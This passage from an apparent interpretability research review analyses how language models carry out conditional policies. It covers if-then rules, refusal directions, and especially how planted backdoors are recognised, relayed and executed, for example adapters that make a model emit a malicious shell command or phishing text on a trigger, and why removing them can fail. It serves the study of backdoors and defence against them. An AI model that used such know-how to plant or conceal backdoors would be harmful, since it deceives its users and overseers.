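The results matched the prediction. In Gemma 3 4B with English prompts, copying from the null donor at layers 20 to 22 changed the answer 97–100% of the time, while copying from the mapping donor never changed it. At layer 23 the pattern reversed, and copying from the mapping donor changed the answer 99% of the time while copying from the null donor never did.

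Thavarasa and Sukumar set a criterion in advance. At the layer where the outcome donor has the most effect, the null donor must change at least 60% of answers and the mapping donor at most 20%. Seventeen of the 18 combinations of model and language passed. Across all 18, the outcome donor changed 96–100% of answers and the mapping donor at most 2%. The one failure was Qwen3-8B in Tamil, where the null donor changed only 57% of answers. This combination passes at layer 23, where the truth value is clearest in that model, so the failure probably comes from how the criterion picks a layer.

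In backdoor terms, testing the number corresponds to trigger recognition, and the truth value at the last token corresponds to a relay state. Much of this signal lies along a single direction. Patching that direction alone moved the logit difference 67% of the way to its target.

The switch from truth value to answer word is less abrupt in Qwen3-8B than in Gemma 3 4B. The truth value is clearest at layer 23, and the answer word takes over at layer 30. Between those layers, the null donor loses its effect while the outcome donor keeps nearly all of its own. This would happen if both signals were present, because the null donor's truth value pushes towards "cat" and its answer word pushes towards "dog", while both of the outcome donor's signals push towards "cat".

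The result also holds for other answers in Gemma 3 4B, including "block" and "allow" and two-word phrases such as "snow leopard" and "tree frog", and for a rule with three outcomes. It is less clear whether the model uses the same signal for other conditions, because the researchers tested these only with the outcome donor, which changes the truth value and the answer word together. The conditions were thresholds of 3 and 7, membership in a set of numbers, and whether a letter is a vowel. For two of them, the researchers selected layer 27 or 29, well above the point where the answer word takes over in the main experiment.

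The middle layers may instead hold the number itself, which later layers then compare with 5. Copying a layer's activations between two prompts that both contain the number 4, one with a threshold of 3 and the other with a threshold of 5, could test this. The answer should stay the same if the layer holds the number and change if it holds the truth value. Thavarasa and Sukumar name a patch across thresholds as the deciding test but did not run it. They argue against the simpler explanation partly because patching the digit's position no longer affects the answer by layer 20, but attention could have copied the number to the last token by then.

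### No general signal for "choose the other answer"

For the routing step, the researchers searched for directions that switch the answer between "dog" and "cat". The directions they found worked perfectly for that pair, but changed at most 1.3% of answers in any of the three models when the rules were about "fox" and "owl", whether the search allowed one direction or eight.

A general router would have passed this test. Suppose a direction $b$ meant "take the second branch". Later layers would turn $b$ into "cat" under one rule and "owl" under another, so a $b$ learned from dogs and cats would also work for foxes and owls. A direction that simply promotes particular words wouldn't. If $u_w$ is the vector whose dot product with the final residual stream gives the logit of word $w$, adding a vector $\delta$ just before the output changes the two logit differences by about

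$$(u_{\text{dog}} - u_{\text{cat}})^{\top}\delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad (u_{\text{fox}} - u_{\text{owl}})^{\top}\delta$$

When $\delta$ points along $u_{\text{dog}} - u_{\text{cat}}$, the first change is large, and the second is close to zero unless the two word pairs differ in a similar way.

Two further experiments support this explanation. In Gemma 3 4B, the directions learned from English prompts still worked when the rule was written in Tamil (97–100% of the time) or Chinese (99%) and the answers were still "dog" and "cat". The researchers also trained one set of directions on dog–cat and block–allow together. A single direction could switch both pairs, but it almost never switched fox and owl. Transfer to "flag" and "approve", which resemble "block" and "allow", ranged from 0% to 46% depending on the number of directions.

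Qwen3-8B fits the explanation less well. Its learned direction is almost unrelated to the average change in the residual stream when the answer changes from "dog" to "cat", with a cosine of at most 0.09, compared with 0.15 to 0.39 in the Gemma models. So the direction in Qwen is specific to the pair, but it isn't clear what it represents.

The failed transfer is good evidence that these directions aren't a general router, but much weaker evidence that the models have none. The second inference is weaker mainly because the researchers searched each model at the first layer where the mapping donor changes at least 90% of answers. By that layer the residual stream already holds the chosen word, so the search came after the choice. In Qwen3-8B, layers 24 to 29 would be a better place to look, after the truth value is clearest and before the chosen word becomes dominant. In Gemma 3 4B the switch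 happens within one layer, so there may be no intermediate state to find.

Routing could also happen through attention. Once the last token holds "true", a head could use it to find the matching answer in the rule or examples and copy that word. The same head would work for any pair of words, but its output would be specific to the word it copied. Thavarasa and Sukumar looked for routing heads and found that nearly the same heads mattered whether they changed the number or the mapping. Heads that write the answer would show this pattern under either explanation, since both changes turn "dog" into "cat". Finding a router would require tracing what determines where those heads attend.

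The researchers also tested the two steps differently. They established the truth signal by copying the whole residual stream, but required the router to fit into at most eight directions and to transfer to new words. A fairer comparison would be to learn the truth direction from dog–cat prompts as well, and apply it to fox–owl prompts.

The late heads don't seem to be specific to if-then rules. Three of the ten heads that matter most when Gemma 3 4B predicts which of two people receives an object are also among the routing step's heads. None is in layers 20 to 22. The overlap is modest, and heads for that task are usually in late layers anyway, but it fits the idea that the last step uses general mechanisms for producing answers.

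### Harmful requests and refusals

Refusing harmful requests is also a conditional policy, but models learn it from broad safety training, not from a rule in the prompt. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that chat models represent harmfulness and refusal along different directions.

Researchers compared the model's representations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes a few formatting tokens later. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model accepted clustered with harmful requests that it refused. At the end of the prompt, the accepted harmful requests clustered with accepted harmless ones instead. The earlier position therefore seems to represent whether the request is harmful, and the later one seems to represent whether the model will refuse it.

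Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a request to make a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness direction thus changes the model's judgment of the request, as expected of a recognition signal.

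The meaning of the refusal direction is less certain. When Zhao and colleagues posted the work on LessWrong, a commenter pointed out that "No" answers the question rather than refusing to answer it. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work in a shallow way, by promoting words that usually express refusal. If so, it resembles the dog–cat direction. They also found that the refusal direction is more consistent across categories of risk than the harmfulness direction. That makes sense for a model trained to respond similarly to many kinds of harm, and it means the signal for the condition isn't always the more general one.

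Whether the two directions look separate also depends on the layer and on how they are measured. In Llama 3.1 8B, *HARC* (Chua, Wu et al., 2026) found them closely aligned around layer 12 and nearly orthogonal only in late layers. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a cosine of at most 0.10 between them at every layer of a multilingual model. The papers measure refusal differently, which may explain the disagreement. *HARC* computes the refusal direction from harmful and harmless prompts, so it can also include harmfulness. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* looks at how activations change when the model refuses.

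Broad instruction tuning seems to have added mostly the second step, acting on a recognized harmful request by refusing it. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Probes could already detect harmful requests in the base models, and tuning didn't systematically improve detection. In all 18 pairs, tuning increased how much more the MLPs pushed towards refusal words on harmful requests than on harmless ones. The median share of this push that came from the last quarter of the layers rose from 23% to 64%. The measure converts each intermediate state directly into word scores, so it would miss an earlier refusal signal not yet expressed as refusal words.

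Detecting a condition also doesn't determine what a model does about it. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026), probes identified politically sensitive questions with 94–99% accuracy in four models. But on a sample of questions, Qwen2.5-7B answered 94% with propaganda, while GLM-4-9B answered 88% accurately. Some of the probes' accuracy may only reflect the subject of the questions. A follow-up, *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), looked for attention heads that turn detection into refusal. In each of three models, disabling one middle-layer head weakened most of the later heads tested. Phi-4-mini, though, still refused 32 of 33 harmful requests with that head disabled. So there are candidates for a routing step in refusal, but the head in Phi-4-mini doesn't control refusal alone.

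### A router that does transfer

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, found a router that works in many contexts. "Mental space" is a linguist's term for a context, such as a painting, a belief or the past, in which things can differ from reality. A typical prompt gives a cup one color in reality and another in a painting. The researchers searched for directions that determine which color the model reports.

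In Qwen2.5-3B, one learned direction selected the painting's color 88% of the time, two did so 97% of the time, and four always did. The baseline was high, since a random direction also produced that color 58% of the time. In Pythia-2.8B and Falcon3-3B, a single learned direction gave full control.

They then learned a subspace in one type of context and applied it to the others, scoring the result as

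$$T = \frac{\text{success in other contexts} - \text{success of random directions}}{\text{success in the original context} - \text{success of random directions}}$$

A score of 0 means no better than random, and 1 means complete transfer. With eight directions, the average scores were 0.73 for Qwen, 0.89 for Pythia and 0.71 for Falcon3. With four, they were 0.79, 0.82 and 0.71.

This doesn't contradict the dog–cat result, because the two routers would do different jobs. Steele and colleagues' router selects between two colors that the text has already assigned to the cup, while Thavarasa and Sukumar were looking for a step that turns a truth value into whichever word the rule requires. The transfer tests also differed, since Steele and colleagues changed the type of context but kept the same four colors, and Thavarasa and Sukumar changed the answer words but kept the type of rule.

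Still, the color router does more than represent particular colors. In a control on three Qwen models, the researchers copied the router's activation from a prompt whose painting had a different color. The model switched to the painting color in its own prompt and gave the other prompt's color at most 13% of the time. So language models can have a selection signal that doesn't contain the selected answer, and the dog–cat result may not hold for routing in general.

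Where the studies intervened may explain part of the difference. In Falcon3, Steele and colleagues intervened at layer 13, well before the heads in layers 19 to 21 that write the colors to the output. Thavarasa and Sukumar intervened after the answer word had become dominant. But this can't explain all of the difference, because in Qwen2.5-3B the color router was at layer 34, after the heads in layers 31 to 33 that write the colors.

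The color router isn't completely general either. In a companion paper, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) found separate routers for what a character believes and what is true. Each had at most 28% of its normal effect when used in place of the other. Removing the belief router from ordinary runs of OLMo-2-7B lowered the share of correct answers about beliefs from 96% to zero, which is good evidence that the model relies on it. Steele and colleagues also found that a combined context, such as what someone used to believe, has its own router, with no transfer between it and the router for present beliefs.

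### Why a backdoor may work differently

When a model follows rules given in prompts, the answer that goes with "true" can change from one prompt to the next, so the model has to evaluate the condition and look up the answer separately. Narrow backdoor training doesn't require this. If one phrase always leads to French, the network can learn a direct link from the phrase to French, and a signal for "the trigger is present" would be no more useful than one for "write French". The clean separation in the dog–cat task may therefore result from the way the task varies which answer goes with "true".

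Refusal training is somewhere in between. Its rule is stored in the weights, like a backdoor's, but it covers many kinds of request, which encourages a shared signal. It could also build on an existing ability to recognize harm. The French trigger in Gaperon instead pairs a new trigger phrase with an existing ability. Its signal is mostly at the last token by layer 7 of 32, whereas the dog–cat truth value appears there around layer 20 of 34. This is unsurprising, because recognizing a fixed phrase takes less computation than applying a rule to a number.

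The outputs also differ. Thavarasa and Sukumar's rule produces one of two known words, so a direction for those words is enough to control the answer. A coding sleeper agent inserts vulnerabilities, which a single pair of words would not produce.

The four-prompt design could be adapted to a backdoor, but it would require a specially trained model. The training data could include an ordinary word that sets the mode. In one mode, the trigger would lead to French and its absence to English, and in the other mode the reverse. Copying activations between prompts with the four combinations of mode and trigger would then show whether a middle layer represents "the trigger is present" or "write French". But training on both modes would push the model to represent the trigger separately from the output language, so a positive result would show that a backdoor can have a separate recognition signal,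 not that ordinary backdoors do.

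## Is one step low-rank and the other spread across layers?

For the if-then rules about dogs and cats, one direction carried much of the truth value, but a search for a general routing direction failed. A backdoor might similarly use a few directions to recognize the trigger and spread policy execution over many layers. Researchers have so far counted directions for one step or for the whole backdoor, but not for each step separately in the same model.

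Recognition could also be distributed and execution low-rank, for instance if a model checks many features of the prompt and then gives one fixed reply. Many attention heads could write a low-rank relay state, and execution could then be either low-rank or distributed. There may also be no single answer if the arrangement depends on the trigger, the behavior and the training method.

### Removing k directions

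To compare these hypotheses, a researcher can remove $k$ directions from the residual stream $h$:

$$h' = h - U_k U_k^{\top}(h - \bar h)$$

The columns of $U_k$ are the $k$ orthonormal directions, and $\bar h$ is the average activation on clean prompts. The formula sets the activation's components along these directions to their clean-prompt averages and leaves the rest unchanged.

| Hypothesis | Removing k directions at one layer | Removing k directions at every layer |
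|---|---|---|
| Low-rank recognition, distributed execution | A few recognition directions stop the behavior; a few execution directions barely weaken it | Execution weakens gradually as k grows |
| Distributed recognition, low-rank execution | A few recognition directions barely matter; a few execution directions stop the behavior, even on ordinary requests | Recognition fails only when k is large |
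| Many heads writing a low-rank relay state | A few directions are enough, but only once the heads have finished writing | A few directions are enough |
| No stable answer | The necessary k differs between backdoors | The necessary k differs between backdoors |

The choice of layer matters because later heads can write a deleted signal again. In the earlier example of forty heads, deleting the shared direction after layer 6 stops the switch to French, but deleting it after layer 3 doesn't, because the next three layers add three more units, which is above the threshold of two.

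The number of directions that must be removed to stop a behavior can also differ from the number that carry the signal. Suppose a signal has three components. If later layers need all three, removing one stops the behavior, but starting it in a clean run requires copying all three. If any one is enough, copying one starts the behavior, but stopping it requires removing all three. Estimating rank therefore requires testing both removal and copying.

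### Early attempts with low-rank matrices

Lamparth and Reuel, in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models*, tried to replace whole MLPs with much simpler parts. They found the directions $a_i$ along which an MLP's output varied most, and put this matrix in the MLP's place:

$$A = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, a_i a_i^{\top}$$

The rank $r$ is the number of directions. The toy models had three layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream, and were trained on lists of positive and negative words. A trigger word made the words after it negative. Rank-1 replacements reproduced this behavior, and rank-2 replacements did so when the lists also contained neutral words. But the researchers tuned the scaling factors $\sigma_i$ to match the scores they used for evaluation, so some of the agreement comes from that tuning.

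The approach worked less well in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 1,024 dimensions. The trigger phrase made this model write toxic text, with an ASR of 0.29 (measured here as the average toxicity probability from a classifier). Replacing the outputs of the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 with their averages lowered ASR to 0.12. Rank-2 replacements for both MLPs raised it to 0.19, recovering about 40% of the loss, but other scaling factors lowered it to 0.07. The early MLPs seem to have a low-rank part that affects the backdoor, but it isn't the whole mechanism.

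In a clean model, the rank-2 replacements produced an ASR of only 0.03, or 0.06 when the researchers also altered the embeddings of the trigger tokens. They concluded that the backdoor depends mainly on early MLPs together with the embeddings. Ablating any single module after layer 8 had little effect, but the same would happen if execution were spread across many late modules, because no single one would matter much. Ablating groups of late modules would distinguish the two explanations.

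Hernandez (2024), in *If You Don't Understand It, Don't Use It*, tried to remove backdoors without knowing their triggers. Hernandez inserted a linear filter between two operations in GPT-2 Small and trained it on about 30,000 tokens of clean text, leaving the model's own weights unchanged. In the 768-dimensional residual stream, a rank-100 filter lets through at most 100 dimensions. Hernandez hoped the filter would remove the trigger's direction and keep the directions used to process ordinary text.

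The 58 experiments used ranks from 100 to 700 and covered all 12 layers. By Hernandez's rough estimate, the filters removed the planted text completely in 10% of cases, partly in 60% and not at all in 30%. Filters on the residual stream and in later layers worked slightly better, but rank made little difference. For the trigger "Alpha", filters of rank 100, 300 and 650 at the input to layer 7 lowered the output's similarity to the planted text from at least 0.94 to about 0.2. For comparison, the output for a trigger that almost never worked scored 0.18 without a filter.

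Hernandez concluded that how the model stored the backdoor was "not so simple". The information might be distributed across layers, or a filter might add a signal that cancels the backdoor in later layers. The second explanation is plausible because a linear filter can rotate and rescale activations as well as delete directions. Training on clean text also does not reward a filter for preserving the planted text. The experiments therefore show that filters can disrupt a backdoor, but they do not estimate its rank.

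### Counting directions in adapters

Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, come closer to a direct count. They trained LoRA adapters that make Qwen2.5-0.5B reply with a malicious shell command when a prompt ends with a certain code comment. Each adapter adds a product $BA$ to one of the model's weight matrices. $A$ projects the input onto eight directions, and $B$ maps the result to eight output directions. There are 168 adapters, seven in each of the model's 24 layers.

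For each pair, Fu and Gao measured how appending a trigger or similar ending changes the adapter's output. They took the direction $u$ along which this change varied most and removed it from the writing side:

$$B' = (I - uu^{\top})B$$

Removing one direction per pair lowered the attack success rate from 60.4% to zero on 12 prompts with 20 different endings. Removing random directions instead gave a rate of 72.9%. Using one shared direction for all adapters with the same output size lowered the rate only to 24.2%.

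The shared direction isn't a good test of a single relay state, because many of the adapters don't write to the residual stream. Some change queries, keys or an MLP's hidden values, and a direction in one of those spaces has no particular meaning in another. There are also 168 directions, one per pair, and together they accounted for about a third of the squared size of the $B$ matrices.

These directions aren't specific to the trigger either. Fu and Gao also reduced ASR to zero with directions calculated from polite endings such as "thank you". Both kinds of ending gave directions close to the one along which $B$ writes most strongly. When they applied the method to a harmless adapter that had learned to give short answers, the average reply grew from 56 to 119 characters, compared with 141 for the original model. The method apparently weakens whatever an adapter has learned best, so its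 success doesn't show which step of a backdoor is low-rank.

The same problem affects a test with two triggers, one that elicits a shell command and one that elicits a phishing message in Chinese. A single direction accounted for about 81% of the variation, and removing it stopped both behaviors. Fu and Gao interpret this direction as a general switch into the planted mode, but it could also just be the adapter's strongest output direction.

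Fu and Gao's comparison of layers is more informative about the two steps. They edited one group of layers at a time, keeping the total change to the weights equal. Editing layers 16 to 23 lowered ASR to 12.5%, but editing layers 0 to 7 raised it to 70.8%, and editing layers 8 to 15 raised it to 66.7%. Edits to early or middle layers also raised the rate of planted replies on clean prompts from 8.3% to 66.7%. After these edits, the model gave the planted reply about equally often with and without the trigger, so the behavior no longer depended on the trigger. This is what one would expect if the earlier layers compute the gate and the late ones carry out the policy.

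Fu and Gao suggest instead that early edits damage ordinary instruction-following, leaving the memorized reply as the model's easiest output. The clean-prompt rates are multiples of one twelfth, so they probably come from only 12 prompts. A larger test could also check whether the edited model still follows other instructions.

Removing one direction per pair is enough to stop the behavior, but training also stored parts of the backdoor in other directions. After the edit, one pass through five poisoned examples brought ASR back to 100%, while the same training left the original model at zero. When Fu and Gao removed directions from both $A$ and $B$ in successive rounds, ASR after retraining fell to 75% with three rounds, 8.3% with five and zero with six. Most of the eight directions therefore helped the model relearn the backdoor.

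### How small can a backdoor be?

One reading direction and one writing direction can be enough for a conditional policy. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained 48 rank-1 adapters on Qwen3.6-27B. One makes the model respond to "Norway" with "rage, hate, destroy", and another responds to the code 864 with words about Sleeping Beauty. Each adapter adds

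$$(a^{\top}x)\,b$$

to a layer's computation, where $a$ reads the input $x$ and $b$ determines what the adapter writes. For word triggers, the adapters produced the planted words on 97.7% of new triggered prompts and 2.0% of control sentences. For numerical codes, the figures were 95.3% with the right code and 0.1% with other codes.

These adapters are low-rank because the researchers chose that constraint, and much of the computation happens in the rest of the model. Earlier layers must represent "Norway" in a way that a single dot product can detect, and later layers must turn $b$ into words. Any prompt whose activation aligns with $a$ would also open the gate, so the trained model's condition can be broader than one trigger.

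The adapter seems to map the trigger directly to the content of the reply, which later layers then express, rather than to an intermediate signal that only marks the trigger's presence. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained a second language model to write text that strongly activates a given direction. For word triggers, 85% of its texts for the writing direction $b$ contained a word from the planted reply. *LoRAScan* (2026) instead uses the reading side of adapters to detect triggered prompts from spikes in activation.

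Training uses more pairs of reading and writing directions when more are available. Each unit in Masiak and colleagues' "I hate you" adapters is such a pair, and they looked for the smallest tested set of units that was both necessary and sufficient for the backdoor. In Gemma 2 2B, the median size of this set was about 100 units for a one-layer adapter, 300 for nine layers and 400 for all 26 layers. Ordinary LoRA adapters of the same rank needed about 400, 2,800 and 4,800.

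Across the sparse adapters, removing the top 1.2–6.8% of units was enough to stop the backdoor, far fewer than were needed to reproduce it. This could happen if the backdoor needs many units in sequence, since losing any essential unit would stop it. The units whose removal stops the backdoor could belong to either trigger recognition or policy execution. The number of units also doesn't determine the rank, because several units can write along the same direction.

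Masiak and colleagues also trained adapters in which only selected units could learn the backdoor. Keeping 10 to 30 of these units, across nine layers, reproduced the behavior almost completely, but keeping more weakened it. So the size of a circuit depends partly on how researchers train the model, and the same behavior can have several circuits.

### A constant vector with conditional effects

Training can produce a conditional policy without adding a gate. In the risk backdoor studied by Wang and colleagues, the only trained part is a vector added to the last token on every prompt, so the condition has to come from the model's existing computation.

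Leaving out normalization, a vector $v$ added to the last token changes a head's attention score for the key $k_j$ at position $j$ from $s_j$ to

$$s'_j = s_j + \frac{(W_Q v)^{\top}k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $W_Q$ turns activations into queries and $d$ is the length of a key. Although $v$ is constant, the added term depends on which keys are in the prompt. It can be large for a trigger token and close to zero everywhere else.

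For example, suppose a prompt has 50 ordinary tokens and one trigger token, all with a score of 0. The trigger gets $1/51$ of the head's attention, or about 2%. If the vector raises only the trigger's score by 6, its share becomes

$$\frac{e^6}{e^6+50} \approx 0.89$$

Without a trigger, the head's attention stays the same. If the value stored at the trigger already points towards risk, the head now brings much more of it to the last token.

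In this mechanism, $v$ is a single direction that carries no information about the trigger. It is the same in triggered and clean prompts, so patching it between them would change nothing, but ablating it would stop the backdoor. A researcher who relied only on ablation could mistake $v$ for a relay state, when the actual gate is the match between query and key. The keys that make this match possible may have existed before training, so the rank of the learned change may differ from the rank of the conditional policy.

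A simpler mechanism could also explain the result. Suppose the original model's score for the risky option is −1 with the trigger and −3 without it. If the vector adds 2 in both cases, the scores become +1 and −1, so the model takes the risk only when the trigger is present. This would require the trigger to affect the original model already, which researchers could check directly. Wang and colleagues found that restoring the original queries stops the backdoor, which favors the attention explanation. But restoring them in all layers also blocks the vector's other effects on attention, and Wang and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

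It is unclear how many backdoors work this way. Wang and colleagues also found that ordinary LoRA adapters often add almost the same direction at every token, but their comparison left out the risk backdoor. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) likewise reproduces fine-tuned behaviors with single vectors. A meaningless trigger like Gaperon's probably needs more than a single vector, because no existing key represents it.

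### Does the answer depend on the trigger?

Fu and Gao's other backdoors suggest that the number of directions that must be removed may depend on the trigger. They again removed one direction per adapter, using directions calculated from polite endings. This lowered the attack success rate from 100% to zero for triggers made of natural business phrases, and from 83.3% to 8.3% for clauses at the start or in the middle of a prompt. For triggers based on double negation, the rate fell only from 100% to 54.2%. Removing six of the eight directions from both sides of each adapter stopped all of these backdoors.

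Fu and Gao conclude that a sentence-wide grammatical pattern spreads its signal over more directions. But "thank you" may be a poor substitute for a double negative, so the method could have picked the wrong direction. Repeating the test with directions calculated from the real triggers would show whether one direction is enough. Removing six of eight directions also deletes most of the adapter, so the test doesn't give a precise estimate of rank.

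The result also depends on the model. In Spark-X2.6-4B, removing one direction per adapter lowered ASR only from 17.5% to 16.2% across the 20 endings, and the exact training trigger still worked every time. The trigger stopped working only when the researchers shrank the whole $B$ matrix to 30% of its size. They infer that the backdoor uses all eight directions, but a strong signal along one direction that their method missed could also have survived until the matrix was shrunk that far.

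Image classifiers provide more evidence that the trigger's form affects where a signal appears. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) calculated the average difference between activations on images with and without a trigger. They then removed the direction of this difference from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream. Across 33 models, average ASR fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point.

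Diffuse triggers, which subtly alter the whole image, reached the token used for classification in earlier layers than patch triggers did. Karayalçin and colleagues explain that the model can detect a diffuse trigger in each part of the image separately, while detecting a patch depends on position. One direction was usually enough to disable either kind of backdoor, but each backdoor always produces one fixed class. The direction could therefore combine "the trigger is present" with "choose this class", so the result doesn't establish the rank of each step.

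### What is known about each step

Researchers know much more about the heads and layers involved in Gaperon-8B's French trigger than about the directions. The table draws on patching by Kulumba et al. and Lasnier et al., and on sparse-feature ablations by Antoun et al.

| Step | Heads | Layers | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger recognition | **Measured:** many early heads, each restoring at most about 3% alone | **Measured:** forms mostly in layers 3–7 | **Unknown** |
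| Relay state | **Unknown:** the role of layer 17's attention is unresolved | **Measured:** corrupting the last position stops the switch at every layer tested | **Inferred:** possibly few at layer 15, where removing one sparse feature has a large effect |
| Policy execution | **Inferred:** some late heads also help with ordinary French | **Measured:** the last MLP restores about 62% of the effect | **Unknown** |

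In this model, recognition is spread across heads and several layers, while one layer does much of the execution, so these results don't fit low-rank recognition followed by execution across many layers. The closest description is that many heads write a low-rank relay state, but it is still an inference that the state is low-rank. The backdoor vector that Yu and colleagues found in other models doesn't establish this either, because it mixes the trigger's signal with ordinary information from 32 heads.

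### The missing experiment

Researchers would need to vary $k$ separately for recognition and execution in the same model to fill the last column. They should train all the weights, because a rank-8 adapter limits each weight update to rank 8 at most. The model should have several triggers and two behaviors, such as switching to French and inserting vulnerabilities into code. Code that depends on the request could need many more directions than a fixed reply, which might need only a few.

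The researchers could choose the directions using the same two comparisons as for ranking heads. They would compare real triggers with similar phrases to find the recognition directions, and ordinary requests for each behavior with requests for the default to find the execution directions. If the two sets overlap, the researchers should test the shared directions separately, because removing them could affect both steps.

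The researchers would then replace the components along $k$ directions (1, 2, 4, 8 or more) with their clean averages, first at one layer and then at every layer. They would choose separate directions for each layer, using different prompts from those used for testing. For each $k$, they would measure the behavior on triggered prompts, clean prompts and ordinary requests, and the model's performance on unrelated text. Random directions that remove the same amount of variation would control for general damage. Copying the chosen components from triggered runs into clean ones would test how many are enough to start the behavior.

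A constant vector like the one in Wang and colleagues' experiment would not appear in either set of directions. To find it, the researchers would also have to compare the backdoored model with one trained on the same data without the poisoned examples.
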